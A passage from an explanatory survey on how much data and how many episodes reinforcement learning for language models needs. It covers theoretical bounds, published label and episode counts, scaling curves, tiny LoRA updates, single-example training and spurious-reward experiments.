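Comparing each new answer with one from the starting model can also fail. If the starting model almost always writes a terrible answer, the new answer wins whether it is the best or merely decent, as with answer C above. Li and Yan instead compare an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy. Their bound on the *regret*, the total shortfall over $T$ rounds, grows as $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$ and only polynomially with the reward range and the number of answers. Under this bound, halving the average shortfall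 per round takes about four times as many rounds when $\beta$ is near zero and eight times as many when it is 1. Li and Yan conjecture that removing the exponential factor always requires such a slower rate. Their proof of the bound covers a single fixed set of answers without prompts, so it doesn't address learning that carries over from one prompt to another.

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) and *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) also prove regret bounds for greedy methods, which simply follow the current reward estimate. The later paper's bound grows only with powers of $\log T$ and no longer depends on how hard the class of reward functions is to explore. But both bounds contain the factor $e^{2\eta}$, where $\eta = 1/\beta$, and this factor is about $2 \times 10^{17}$ when $\beta = 0.05$.

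### Coverage and the first success

In reinforcement learning, the policy's own answers are the data, so coverage depends on how often the starting model produces good ones. Let $p$ be the pass rate and $N$ the expected number of episodes up to and including the first success. The first attempt costs one episode and, with probability $1-p$, leaves the learner where it started. Hence

$$N = 1 + (1-p)N, \qquad N = \frac{1}{p}.$$

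A model with a pass rate of 0.001 on a prompt needs 1,000 episodes on average to get its first success, and about 3,000 for a 95% chance of at least one. A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of episodes that all fail, so until the first success, only progress on other prompts can raise the pass rate.

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) proves that any method that can only sample answers from the starting model and look up whole-answer scores needs, in the worst case, a number of scores proportional to the coverage coefficient. This coefficient is the largest factor by which the target policy raises the probability of any answer. If the target is the starting model restricted to its correct answers, each correct answer becomes $1/p$ times as likely, so the coefficient is $1/p$.

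Pass rates can fall exponentially with the length of the task. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently. It completes the task about once in 38,000 attempts. If a checker marked every step and the model could retry only the step it failed, it would need about 111 attempted steps in total.

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves a similar contrast for a simplified model that generates one token at a time. With whole-answer rewards, policy gradients efficiently make answers more likely if the starting model already gives them reasonable probability. To go well beyond what the starting model can do, the number of scored answers needed may grow exponentially with answer length. Accurate rewards for each token reduce this growth, if they can be obtained.

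The pass rate also depends on the maximum length of an answer. *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) models the number of tokens the starting model needs to reach a correct solution, and defines the pass rate as the probability that this number is within the limit. Suppose a solution is equally likely to appear at every token, takes 10,000 tokens on average, and ends the episode. A limit of 2,000 tokens gives a pass rate of 18%, and a limit of 20,000 gives 86%. The longer limit reduces the expected number of episodes needed for a success from 5.5 to 1.2, but the expected total number of tokens is 10,000 in both cases.

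### Whole-answer and step-level feedback

The 100-step task suggests that step-level feedback has an exponential advantage. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that in one important setting it doesn't. They consider a fixed set of $n$ answers, each with $H$ steps and one total score. Their method looks for step rewards that add up to the observed totals, and then uses these estimates in place of step labels. For any policy, the resulting error in its estimated value is at most about

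$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}} \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}} .$$

The coefficient $C_{\text{sa}}$ is the largest factor by which the policy reaches some situation and takes some step there more often than the data do. It can be far smaller than the corresponding factor for whole answers. Suppose an answer has 20 steps with two options each, the data were generated by tossing a coin at every step, and the best policy always takes the same option at each step. The best policy then produces its full sequence about a million times as often as the data do. If the situation depends only on the step number, the policy takes each step just twice as often, so $C_{\text{sa}}$ is 2, and the theorem needs only this smaller factor. The same improvement applies to preference labels and DPO.

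For language models, the saving depends on what counts as a situation. If a situation is the entire text so far, the one before the last token already includes every earlier token of the answer, so the two coefficients are equal. The smaller coefficient applies only if different texts can count as the same situation, as when two differently worded solutions both have 60 + 42 left to add. Step labels on the same fixed answers have no exponential advantage, because nobody can mark good steps that the answers don't contain. In the 100-step task, the advantage came from being able to go back and retry.

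*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) determines more exactly how much extra fixed data whole-answer scores require. Using them instead of step labels adds one factor of $H$, the number of steps per answer, to the number of answers needed. For 20-step answers, that could mean 20 times as many answers. But labelling every step takes 20 judgements per answer, so the total number of judgements could be about the same.

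Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, extend the comparison to a learner that gathers its own data. Their algorithm learns from whole-answer scores in about $C_{\text{cov}}\,d\,H^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, where $d$ now measures the complexity of the candidate reward and value functions. The coverability $C_{\text{cov}}$ is small if one fixed distribution over situations and steps gives reasonable weight to everything that any candidate policy might do. A standard algorithm with step rewards has the same bound except for a factor of about $H$. Preferences between pairs of answers also suffice, at a similar rate.

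The same paper constructs tasks with only two steps and $d$ unknown parameters. In these tasks, a learner that receives step rewards can find a nearly optimal policy in about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, while any algorithm that receives only total scores needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with $d$.

In a simplified example, the learner chooses a direction in $d$-dimensional space, and $x$ measures how closely it matches a hidden direction, minus a threshold. The first step gives a reward of $x$ and the second gives $\max(0, -x)$, so the total is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. A learner that sees the first reward can work out the hidden direction from about $d$ well-chosen attempts, but one that sees only the total gets 0 almost every time, because very few directions are close to the hidden one.

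The two results differ in whether they assume bounded coverability. In the hard tasks, the candidate policies choose among exponentially many different directions, and no single distribution can give reasonable weight to them all. Learning from step rewards is still easy because each reward has a simple mathematical form, but adding the rewards together hides that form. A language model with a 10% pass rate on a task needs only ten episodes on average to succeed once, so such a gap can't prevent it from finding a success. The danger is greater on long tasks that the model almost never completes.

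Chen, Jia and colleagues also warn against fitting a reward model separately and then exploring with it, an approach similar to the usual RLHF procedure. In the worst case, errors in the reward model prevent the learner from collecting the data that would correct them, however many episodes it runs. Their algorithm avoids this by estimating rewards and the values of future steps together.

Step rewards don't necessarily require human labels for each step. The advantage of a step is the expected final score after taking it minus the expected final score before taking it. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantages under any policy can serve as step rewards without changing which policy is best. Developers can estimate these advantages by having a model complete the answer several times from each point, which reduces human labeling but takes more episodes and computation.

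### What a binary reward leaves open

Even with unlimited episodes, the reward alone may not determine which policy training should reach. If every correct answer scores 1, a policy that always gives the same correct answer has the same perfect average as one that gives many different correct answers. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that infinitely many policies usually achieve the maximum average reward.

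A KL penalty breaks the tie. With penalty strength $\beta$, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, this policy approaches the *filtered model*, which is the starting model with its wrong answers removed and the relative probabilities of its correct answers unchanged. The filtered model is the always-correct policy closest to the starting model in KL divergence.

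A network may be unable to represent the filtered model exactly, and a small $\beta$ can then favor a policy that resembles it much less than another available policy does. Dymetman gives an example with three correct and two wrong answers, where the starting model is correct half the time. A varied policy is correct 93% of the time and keeps the original proportions among correct answers. A concentrated policy is correct 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. At a $\beta$ of 0.05, the average reward minus the KL penalty is 0.908 for the varied policy and 0.919 for the concentrated one. The varied policy scores higher only if $\beta$ is above about 0.064.

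Dymetman argues that this mechanism helps explain why RLVR often makes a single answer more accurate while reducing the chance that at least one of many sampled answers is correct. A graded reward can distinguish among acceptable answers, but it may not preserve variety. If one answer has the highest score and there is no KL penalty, the best policy gives that answer every time.

### Networks with billions of parameters

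The theorems mostly assume the learner finds the best fit to its data, however much computation that takes, but training a large network doesn't guarantee this. Zhu and colleagues also keep the features fixed, while real reward-model training changes them, and they note that their cautious method may not be directly usable with a neural network.

At realistic model sizes, the formulas are a poor guide to how much data training actually takes. For a reward model with 4,096 fixed features and a largest reward of 4, bringing the bound of Zhu and colleagues down to half a point takes about 50 million labels, if the unspecified constant and the coverage term are both 1. Bounds that contain $\log|\mathcal{R}|$ require even more data if all the parameters can change. Eight billion parameters of 16 bits each allow so many different networks that this logarithm is about 90 billion, and the bound of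 Jia and colleagues is informative only with more than that many scored answers. These amounts would be enough even in the worst case, but developers train useful reward models with far fewer labels.

Counting parameters ignores how much the pretrained model already knows. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the parameter count with the size of a compressed description of the trained model. For scores between 0 and 1, $m$ prompts and $n$ answers to each, the main part of the bound on the difference between performance on training prompts and on new ones is

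$$\left(1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right)\sqrt{\frac{B}{2m}},$$

where $B$ grows with the compressed size. With 10,000 prompts and 16 answers to each, keeping this below 10 percentage points requires a description of less than about 185 bits. No whole language model compresses that far, so such a tight guarantee is possible only if the description takes the pretrained model as given and records just what training changed. Extra answers to the same prompts help little: going from 16 per prompt to infinitely many reduces the bound by only a fifth, while four times as many prompts would halve it.

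## How many labels and episodes reported training runs have used

Published RLHF projects have used between about 700 and 1.4 million human comparisons, far fewer than the 50 million in the worst-case calculation for a reward model with 4,096 features. Recent training runs for reasoning use no preference labels and up to about 15 million episodes. Developers chose these amounts, and few repeated their training with fewer labels or episodes to see whether that would have been enough.

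### Labels, prompts and episodes in published runs

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on human comparisons. People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the better one, about 700 times for a robot task and 5,500 times for an Atari game. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to text, using about 5,000 labels to make story continuations more descriptive and up to 60,000 for summarization. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) describe collecting 1.4 million comparisons for Meta's chat models, in batches as the models improved.

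For reasoning models, the useful counts are prompts and episodes. According to Thinking Machines, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems for 7,400 steps. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B for 200 steps, each with 512 problems and 16 answers per problem, then continued to step 350.

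| Run | Human labels | Distinct prompts in reinforcement learning | Episodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atari games, 2017 | 5,500 per game | none | not comparable |
| GPT-2, descriptive stories, 2019 | 4,992 | not stated | 1 million |
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | about 65,000 | about 120,000 | 1 million |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | rankings for about 33,000 prompts | about 31,000 | 256,000 |
| Llama 2, 2023 | 1.4 million | not stated | 100,000 to 200,000 with PPO |
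| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 2025 | none | at most 333,000 | 5.3 million |
| Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, 2025 | none | about 10,000 | 320,000 |
| 8-billion-parameter model, 2025 | none | about 52,000 | probably 15 million |
| Qwen3-14B, 2026 | none | 48,000 | 1.6 million, then 2.9 million |

The 8-billion-parameter run probably used about 15 million episodes, which is 7,400 steps with 2,048 answers each. Khatri and colleagues give the batch size as 2,048 prompts, and with 16 answers to each prompt the total would be 242 million. But they also describe their larger batches as 2.5 times the usual 768 answers, or 1,920, so the figure of 2,048 probably refers to answers.

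In the RLHF runs on text, the number of labels grew almost 300-fold in four years, while the number of episodes stayed at or below a million. The story task used 200 episodes per label, the Reddit summaries 15, InstructGPT about 8 per ranking and Llama 2 about 0.1. The Llama 2 figure excludes the answers that Meta sampled and scored to fine-tune the model on the best ones. Even so, by 2023 Meta was collecting far more human labels per episode than the early projects had.

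The labels also differ in how much information they convey. Each label in the story task picked the best of four continuations, which conveys up to 2 bits. An InstructGPT ranking can convey several times as much. Each Llama 2 label compared two answers.

The counts also leave out what the model already knew when reinforcement learning began. Khatri and colleagues first fine-tuned their model on 32 billion tokens of worked reasoning, whereas R1-Zero started directly from a pretrained model. Thinking Machines chose Llama 3.1 for its mathematics runs because the Qwen models were pretrained on data that improves their mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning adds. Model size also matters, since a larger model in Khatri and colleagues' experiments surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model with only a sixth of the computation for reinforcement learning.

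### A failed attempt with 7,400 ratings

Developers seldom publish failures, so reported runs are biased toward label and episode counts that worked. Gwern Branwen's *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* is a well-documented exception. From November 2019 to January 2020, Gwern used the code OpenAI had released with Ziegler and colleagues' work to try to improve a small GPT-2 model that wrote folk tunes in a text notation.

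Gwern did 23 rounds of training and rating, listening to about ten seconds of each tune and judging about 200 pairs an hour. This produced 7,429 ratings, a slight overcount because each tie counts as two. The policy kept collapsing into endless repetitions of a note or phrase. Strengthening the KL penalty changed how the collapse happened but didn't prevent it.

In a final blind test, Gwern preferred the tuned model's music in 93 of 210 comparisons, or 44%. Random choices would give a share between 43% and 57% about 95% of the time, so the result is consistent with no effect.

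Gwern mainly suspected that the reward model had too few ratings to learn from. The comparisons may also have been inefficient, because each involved two unrelated tunes. Ziegler and colleagues had people compare continuations of the same text. These differ in fewer ways, so a preference between them gives more information about what made one better. Gwern likens this to running an experiment on identical twins.

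Two other suspected causes are unrelated to the number of ratings. Gwern chose the learning rate and other training settings by intuition, without a systematic search. To save time, he also used a script to mark tunes with broken notation or obvious repetition as losers. These automatic judgements made up about 70% of the 25,508 total, and the reward model may have learned to detect faulty notation instead of good music.

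The story task in OpenAI's code used 4,992 labels, fewer than Gwern collected. Musical taste may be harder to learn than descriptiveness, but Gwern's failed run also trained on far fewer episodes. Gwern had two consumer graphics cards and cut the batch from 512 episodes to 18, so the last round's 7,000 or so steps amount to about 126,000 episodes, compared with OpenAI's million. Because the task, hardware, batch size and number of episodes all differed, the experiment can't show how many ratings would have been enough.

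### What "converged" means

A run has converged when further training no longer improves the policy. Whether that has happened depends on the training problems and on how developers measure improvement.

The small reasoning model ProRL-1.5B-v2 had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU-hours of training on about 136,000 problems. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of continuing its training. Another 3,600 GPU-hours on the same problems raised the model's average score on six benchmarks by 0.49 percentage points. About 1,100 GPU-hours on 400 new kinds of computer-generated problems raised it by 3.37 points, so the model could still improve when given different problems.

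Zeng and colleagues showed how this happens in a simpler experiment, where they trained a model to sort lists of numbers. When the lists stayed short, the model learned to sort them all correctly, so every answer in a group earned the same score and learning stopped. The updates continued when the lists grew longer as the model improved. The variety of problems also mattered, even though a program can generate unlimited sorting problems: models trained on 256 kinds of problem did better on 50 unfamiliar kinds than models trained on 1, 4 or 16.

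Where to stop training can also depend on the measure used. When Khatri and colleagues trained with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stalled while scores on held-out problems from the training set were still rising. Cheng and colleagues often found that, after training, the model solved more problems when it had one attempt at each but fewer when it had 1,024, which is the pattern Dymetman tries to explain.

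Many runs end for other reasons. Cheng and colleagues had set a limit of 200 steps, and mathematics scores kept rising when they trained past it. Khatri and colleagues' first recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than a tenth of the answers exceeded the length limit. Meta stopped Llama 2's PPO training early based on tests on held-out prompts. RLHF training can also go on too long. Stiennon and colleagues found that when they optimized a policy too hard against the reward model, people liked its summaries less even though the reward model scored them higher.

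*When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses *samples-to-target*, the number of episodes a method takes to reach a chosen score, which doesn't require convergence and is separate from the time needed. Larger batches let the hardware generate answers up to 2.29 times as fast, and with retuned settings they cut the time to the target by up to 29%. With the learning rate unchanged, however, a larger batch took longer to reach the target despite faster generation, most likely because it needed more episodes.

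Extra episodes help some models far more than others. *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-tuning* (2026) compares training with one answer per prompt to training with 64. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using 64 answers raised a Qwen model's test accuracy from 48% to 65%. On the harder MATH problems, it raised an OLMo model's accuracy only from 19% to 23%.

### Separating the final level from the speed

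Khatri and colleagues ask how high a training method can eventually get and how quickly it gets there. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on the question and fitted each run with the curve

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $C$ is computation in GPU-hours, $R(C)$ is the average pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems, and $R_0$ is the starting pass rate. The ceiling $A$ is the pass rate the curve approaches with unlimited training. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation at which the policy has made half its eventual gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. The curve is S-shaped when computation is plotted on a logarithmic scale.

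Suppose two methods start at 20% and both have $B = 1$. One has a ceiling of 50% and makes half its gain in 2,000 GPU-hours. The other has a ceiling of 60% but takes 10,000 GPU-hours to make half its gain.

| GPU-hours | Faster method, ceiling 50% | Slower method, ceiling 60% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | 35% | 27% |
| 22,000 | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| 100,000 | 49% | 56% |

The faster method is more efficient for any target below 47.5%, but it never reaches 50%, however long it trains. Someone relying on a short experiment would therefore pick the wrong method for a long run. Khatri and colleagues found that small batches likewise looked better early in training, but large ones ended higher. Allowing longer answers also slowed early progress but raised the maximum performance.

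The exponent $B$ determines how much more computation a run needs to go from 20% to 80% of its eventual gain. The share of the gain already made, divided by the share still to come, equals $(C/C_{\text{mid}})^B$. Between those two points this ratio rises from 1/4 to 4, or 16-fold, so computation must grow by a factor of $16^{1/B}$, which is 16 if $B$ is 1 and 4 if $B$ is 2. In one comparison, the recipe that Khatri and colleagues settled on had an exponent of 2.01, which gives a factor of 4.0, and a version with a different loss function had an exponent of 1.77, which gives 4.8.

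Some choices changed the ceiling, $A$, at least in the early experiments. Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised $A$ from 0.52 to 0.61. Both versions used the same right-or-wrong score as feedback, so the improvement came from software that made better use of it. Once the researchers had combined all their improvements, however, removing any one of them usually left the ceiling about the same and mainly slowed training. Three repeated runs gave values of $A$ within 0.015 of each other, and the researchers treat differences below 0.02 as noise.

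For the longest run, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and correctly predicted the next 50,000. The fitted ceiling was 0.645, and the actual curve levelled off near 0.65. A power law, the kind of formula researchers usually fit to pretraining, predicted a ceiling of 1.0 from the same data. Without the first 5,000 GPU-hours, the power law predicted 0.74, while the S-shaped curve still predicted 0.645.

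The fitted curves leave out the first pass through the problems, about 1,000 steps or 770,000 episodes. Early episodes are often the most productive, and in most of these runs the pass rate rose fast during this phase. The curves also measure training in GPU-hours instead of episodes. If answers get longer during training, each GPU-hour yields fewer of them, so a curve can flatten even if every episode is as useful as before.

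### A ceiling or a straight line

Other developers describe scores as rising in a straight line against the logarithm of computation, so that each doubling of computation adds the same number of points. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports such gains over many thousands of steps. A percentage score can't keep rising this way because it stops at 100%. The finished model answers 97.0% of the questions correctly on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, so its score on that test can rise by at most 3 points.

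An S-shaped curve is almost straight near its middle, so when Cheng and colleagues fitted a straight line and an S-shaped curve to the first 200 steps of two runs, the fits were nearly indistinguishable. They then trained to step 350, almost doubling the computation. The run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line. The other run, whose data also included 5,000 programming problems, levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted. Both formulas predicted mathematics scores well but were less reliable for programming and planning.

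Cheng and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified model of how a policy chooses among reasoning strategies, either formula is a good approximation over a limited range. A close fit is therefore weak evidence about whether a ceiling exists. Levelling off is easier to see in a narrow task. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), performance rose sharply when training reached 2.4 billion tokens, then barely changed between 4.8 and 9.6 billion.

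### Ord's estimate of a 10,000-fold increase

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares two ways to improve OpenAI's reasoning models: using more computation for reinforcement learning, and using more computation for inference, when the model answers a question. He concludes that a gain that takes 100 times as much computation in inference typically takes 10,000 times as much in reinforcement learning.

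The web version, *How well does RL scale?*, reads these rates off OpenAI's published charts. On AIME problems, going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times as much training, which is 15 percentage points for each tenfold increase. A second chart, for o1 and o3, shows a rise from about 26% to 88% for the same increase in training. If 100 times as much inference gives the same 60-point gain, each tenfold increase gives 30 points. Ten times as much reinforcement learning would then raise scores by about as much as three times as much inference.

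Ord argues that such increases were feasible only because developers started with very little computation. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took 100,000 GPU-hours, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of the computation used for pretraining. A 27-fold increase would use about as much computation as pretraining did, and a 10,000-fold increase would use 375 times as much. Ord therefore expects most further gains from this kind of training to come from longer reasoning, which requires more computation every time someone uses the model.

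Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data on reinforcement learning are thin and that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly. The first objection is strong, because the longer of Ord's two trends combines three orders of magnitude from o1 with one from o3, and Ord knew of no training curves from OpenAI for any other benchmark. The second objection concerns Ord's economic conclusion. Even if a model needs much more inference to reach a new level of capability today, the extra cost may not last.

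How much extra inference can make up for less training is also uncertain outside the range of the charts. If the same ratio held everywhere, a model with 10,000 times less reinforcement learning could match its successor by generating 100 times as much text. But models learn to use long reasoning partly through reinforcement learning, so a model with very little of it might gain much less from the extra text.

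The small number of bits per episode can't fully explain the slow gains. If every episode carried a tenth of the information, a policy might need ten times as many episodes to reach each score. On a logarithmic scale, this would move the whole curve to the right without making it flatter. Longer answers could flatten it. If answer length grows in proportion to the number of episodes so far, the total number of tokens grows with the square of the number of episodes. A hundred times as many tokens then covers only ten times as many episodes, which halves the gain per tenfold increase in computation.

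Ord's trend is also far flatter than the curves Khatri and colleagues fitted. With a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 100%, a rise from 20% to 80% over a factor of 10,000 corresponds to an exponent $B$ of about 0.3, compared with about 2 in their runs. The two exponents measure different things. Khatri and colleagues followed one recipe on one set of problems, starting from a model that had already learned to reason, and its pass rate levelled off at about 0.65. OpenAI's charts span four orders of magnitude and two generations of models, and a developer that keeps adding problems and improving its methods can keep raising the ceiling.

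## How small a change to the model reinforcement learning makes

If an episode can teach a policy at most about 1 bit, the model needs to store little from a training run. In the Thinking Machines mathematics run of 320,000 episodes, the model would need to store at most about 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. Researchers have tested this prediction by limiting how much of the model can change during training. Tiny changes are enough for large gains on mathematics benchmarks, though finding them still takes many episodes.

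### Low-rank adaptation

A language model consists mostly of large matrices of numbers, and full training adjusts every entry. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each matrix $W$ and trains a correction, called an adapter, built from two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \gamma BA .$$

Here $W$ has $d_{\text{out}}$ rows and $d_{\text{in}}$ columns, $B$ is $d_{\text{out}} \times r$, $A$ is $r \times d_{\text{in}}$, and $\gamma$ is a fixed scaling factor. The adapter has *rank* $r$ and $r(d_{\text{in}} + d_{\text{out}})$ trainable parameters. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, a rank-1 adapter has 8,192 parameters, compared with 16.8 million entries in the full matrix. A rank-1 adapter responds to only one feature of the matrix's input and always adds a multiple of the same vector to the output.

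Schulman's team at Thinking Machines trained Llama-3.1-8B with reinforcement learning on problems from GSM8K and MATH. Rank-1 adapters reached the same peak accuracy as full training, within the noise of the runs, when each method used its best learning rate. But in supervised training, low-rank adapters fell behind once the data exceeded their capacity.

The result agrees with the prediction but doesn't test it closely. A rank-1 adapter for this model has about 3 million parameters. Schulman cites earlier work showing that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, so the adapter could hold about 6 million bits, almost 20 times the most that the rewards could have provided. Rank 1 might therefore have been enough even if each episode had taught the model several bits.

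A smaller update also didn't reduce the number of episodes needed. When the team trained Qwen3-8B on DeepMath, a larger and harder set of problems, accuracy rose almost identically at every LoRA rank and with full training. LoRA needs only about two thirds as much arithmetic per training pass as full training, but the policy still has to generate as many answers.

If the adapter size needed depended on the amount of information in the rewards, richer feedback should require a higher rank. *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a Stanford course project by Gernitis, tested this on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, using one reward per answer, per step or per token. In all three cases, rank 1 matched full training to within the noise of a 100-problem test. Gernitis concludes that the amount of information in the rewards doesn't determine the rank needed. But each run had only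 1,600 episodes of at most 1,536 tokens, so even the smallest adapter may have had room for everything the model learned from the richest feedback.

### Training 13 parameters

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested much smaller updates with a method they call TinyLoRA:

$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i\Big)V^{\top}.$$

The matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from a standard decomposition of $W$ and capture the two directions in which it acts most strongly. The $P_i$ are fixed random matrices. Training changes only the weights $v_i$, which all layers can share. With 13 weights of 16 bits each, the whole update takes 26 bytes, or 208 bits.

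With this update, reinforcement learning brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 91% on GSM8K. That is a gain of 15 points over the 76% baseline in the paper's text, but only about 3 points over the 88.2% baseline in its main results table. The table takes its figures for the untrained and fully trained models from another paper, so differences in testing may explain why the baselines disagree.

The results on harder benchmarks are more informative because the model had more room to improve. Morris and colleagues trained the model for these benchmarks on the 8,523 hardest problems in a larger set.

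| Trained parameters | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Average of six benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 88.2% | 64.6% | 3.3% | 30.0% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 74.6% | 16.0% | 54.5% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 76.6% | 16.7% | 57.5% | 53.2% |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 78.2% | 20.0% | 62.5% | 55.2% |

On average, training 13 parameters achieved about two thirds of the gain from full training, and training 196 achieved 87%. Other models needed larger updates. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started lower and had more to gain, training 196 parameters achieved only 29% of the full improvement. Within a model family, larger models needed fewer trained parameters.

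The GSM8K run made three passes through 7,500 problems, with four answers to each problem per pass. That makes 90,000 episodes for a 208-bit update, or about 430 episodes per stored bit. Limited storage therefore can't explain why training takes so many episodes. Most of them go into finding the right update despite the noise.

Supervised training did much worse than reinforcement learning with small updates. It reached 83% on GSM8K with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, compared with 95% for reinforcement learning with 120. Supervised training worked best with at least a million parameters. Morris and colleagues suggest that a worked solution doesn't indicate which of its features matter, so the model has to store incidental details along with useful ones. In reinforcement learning, only features that affect success correlate with the reward, and the effects of the others cancel out over many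 samples.

However, the comparison changes both the training method and the source of the solutions. The supervised runs used solutions that the model hadn't written, while reinforcement learning used the model's own. Copying an unfamiliar style could take up much of a small update. Supervised training of the same 13 parameters on the model's own correct answers would help separate the two effects.

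### One problem and 1.9 million episodes

Training can also succeed with very few problems. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single mathematics problem. Its score on MATH500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, and its average on six benchmarks from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems gave almost the same results. According to *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026), training on one well-chosen mathematics problem can also improve a model's performance in physics, chemistry and biology.

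Training on one problem can still take many episodes. Wang and colleagues filled each batch with 128 copies of the problem and sampled eight answers to each copy, for 1,024 episodes per step. With one of their best problems, which asks for the wind speed that exerts a given pressure on a sail, the model reached its highest MATH500 score at step 1,860, after 1.9 million episodes. That is more episodes than OpenAI used to train its summarization policy on about 120,000 prompts.

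Those 1.9 million episodes provided very little information about the task. The answer key gives 12.8, which the untrained model answered 6.3% of the time, so learning that this is the expected answer provides about 4 bits. Apart from the required answer format, the model could learn nothing else from the rewards. The more accurate answer is 12.7, which the untrained model gave 57.8% of the time, so learning that this is correct provides only 0.8 bits. Training with 12.7 as the key worked about as well as training with 12.8.

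Other parts of the training procedure explain much of the gain. Wang and colleagues added an entropy bonus, which encourages the model to spread its probability over more tokens. Training for 20 steps with only this bonus and no reward raised the MATH500 score by 27 points, to 63.4%. Part of the improvement also came from fixing the format of answers. In one example, the untrained model kept repeating a word and never gave a final answer.

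The reward still mattered, since it raised the score to 71.8% without the bonus. When the answer key gave 4, a wrong answer that the model could learn to produce, the score reached only 57.0%, lower than with no reward. The difference between reward and no reward was also larger on the six-benchmark average, where the bonus alone brought the model to 25.0%.

The bonus also helps explain why the model kept improving after it had mastered the problem. Its accuracy on the training problem approached 100% before step 100, so most groups of answers had equal scores and zero advantages. Its average test score still rose another 3.4 points by step 1,540. Without the bonus, the model improved little after step 150.

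### Rewards that carry no information

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) kept the usual training procedure but replaced the correct rewards with poor or meaningless ones. Their main model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer before training | 27.1 |
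| A common but wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular: a coin toss decided | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss carry no information about which answers are correct, yet they produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. A rise in a benchmark score alone therefore doesn't show how much a model has learned from its rewards, so experimenters need a comparison run with uninformative rewards. Here, the run with correct rewards gained 7.7 points more than the run with coin-toss rewards.

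Random rewards raise the probability of each answer as often as they lower it, so the changes should cancel on average. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, the rule in PPO and GRPO that stops pushing a token's probability once it has moved by a set fraction. With a limit of 20%, an update stops raising a token's probability from 0.01 once it reaches 0.012. A token with a probability of 0.9 never reaches its upper limit of 1.08, because no probability can exceed 1. Clipping therefore blocks more of the increases for rare tokens, and training makes the model favor its already likely tokens even more.

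One of those habits, writing Python code, was useful for this model. It wrote code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run it. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 35.0% for answers without it. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. Making the model begin with a sentence about using Python raised its score to 64.4% without any training. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain, and individual runs got better or worse by chance.

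Memorization is another possible explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen's training data included the benchmark. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, reports that when given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark free of such leaks, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the effect to particular layers, where training activates memorized answers. Shao and colleagues also found a clear advantage for correct rewards on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models. The other rewards changed scores on that test by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

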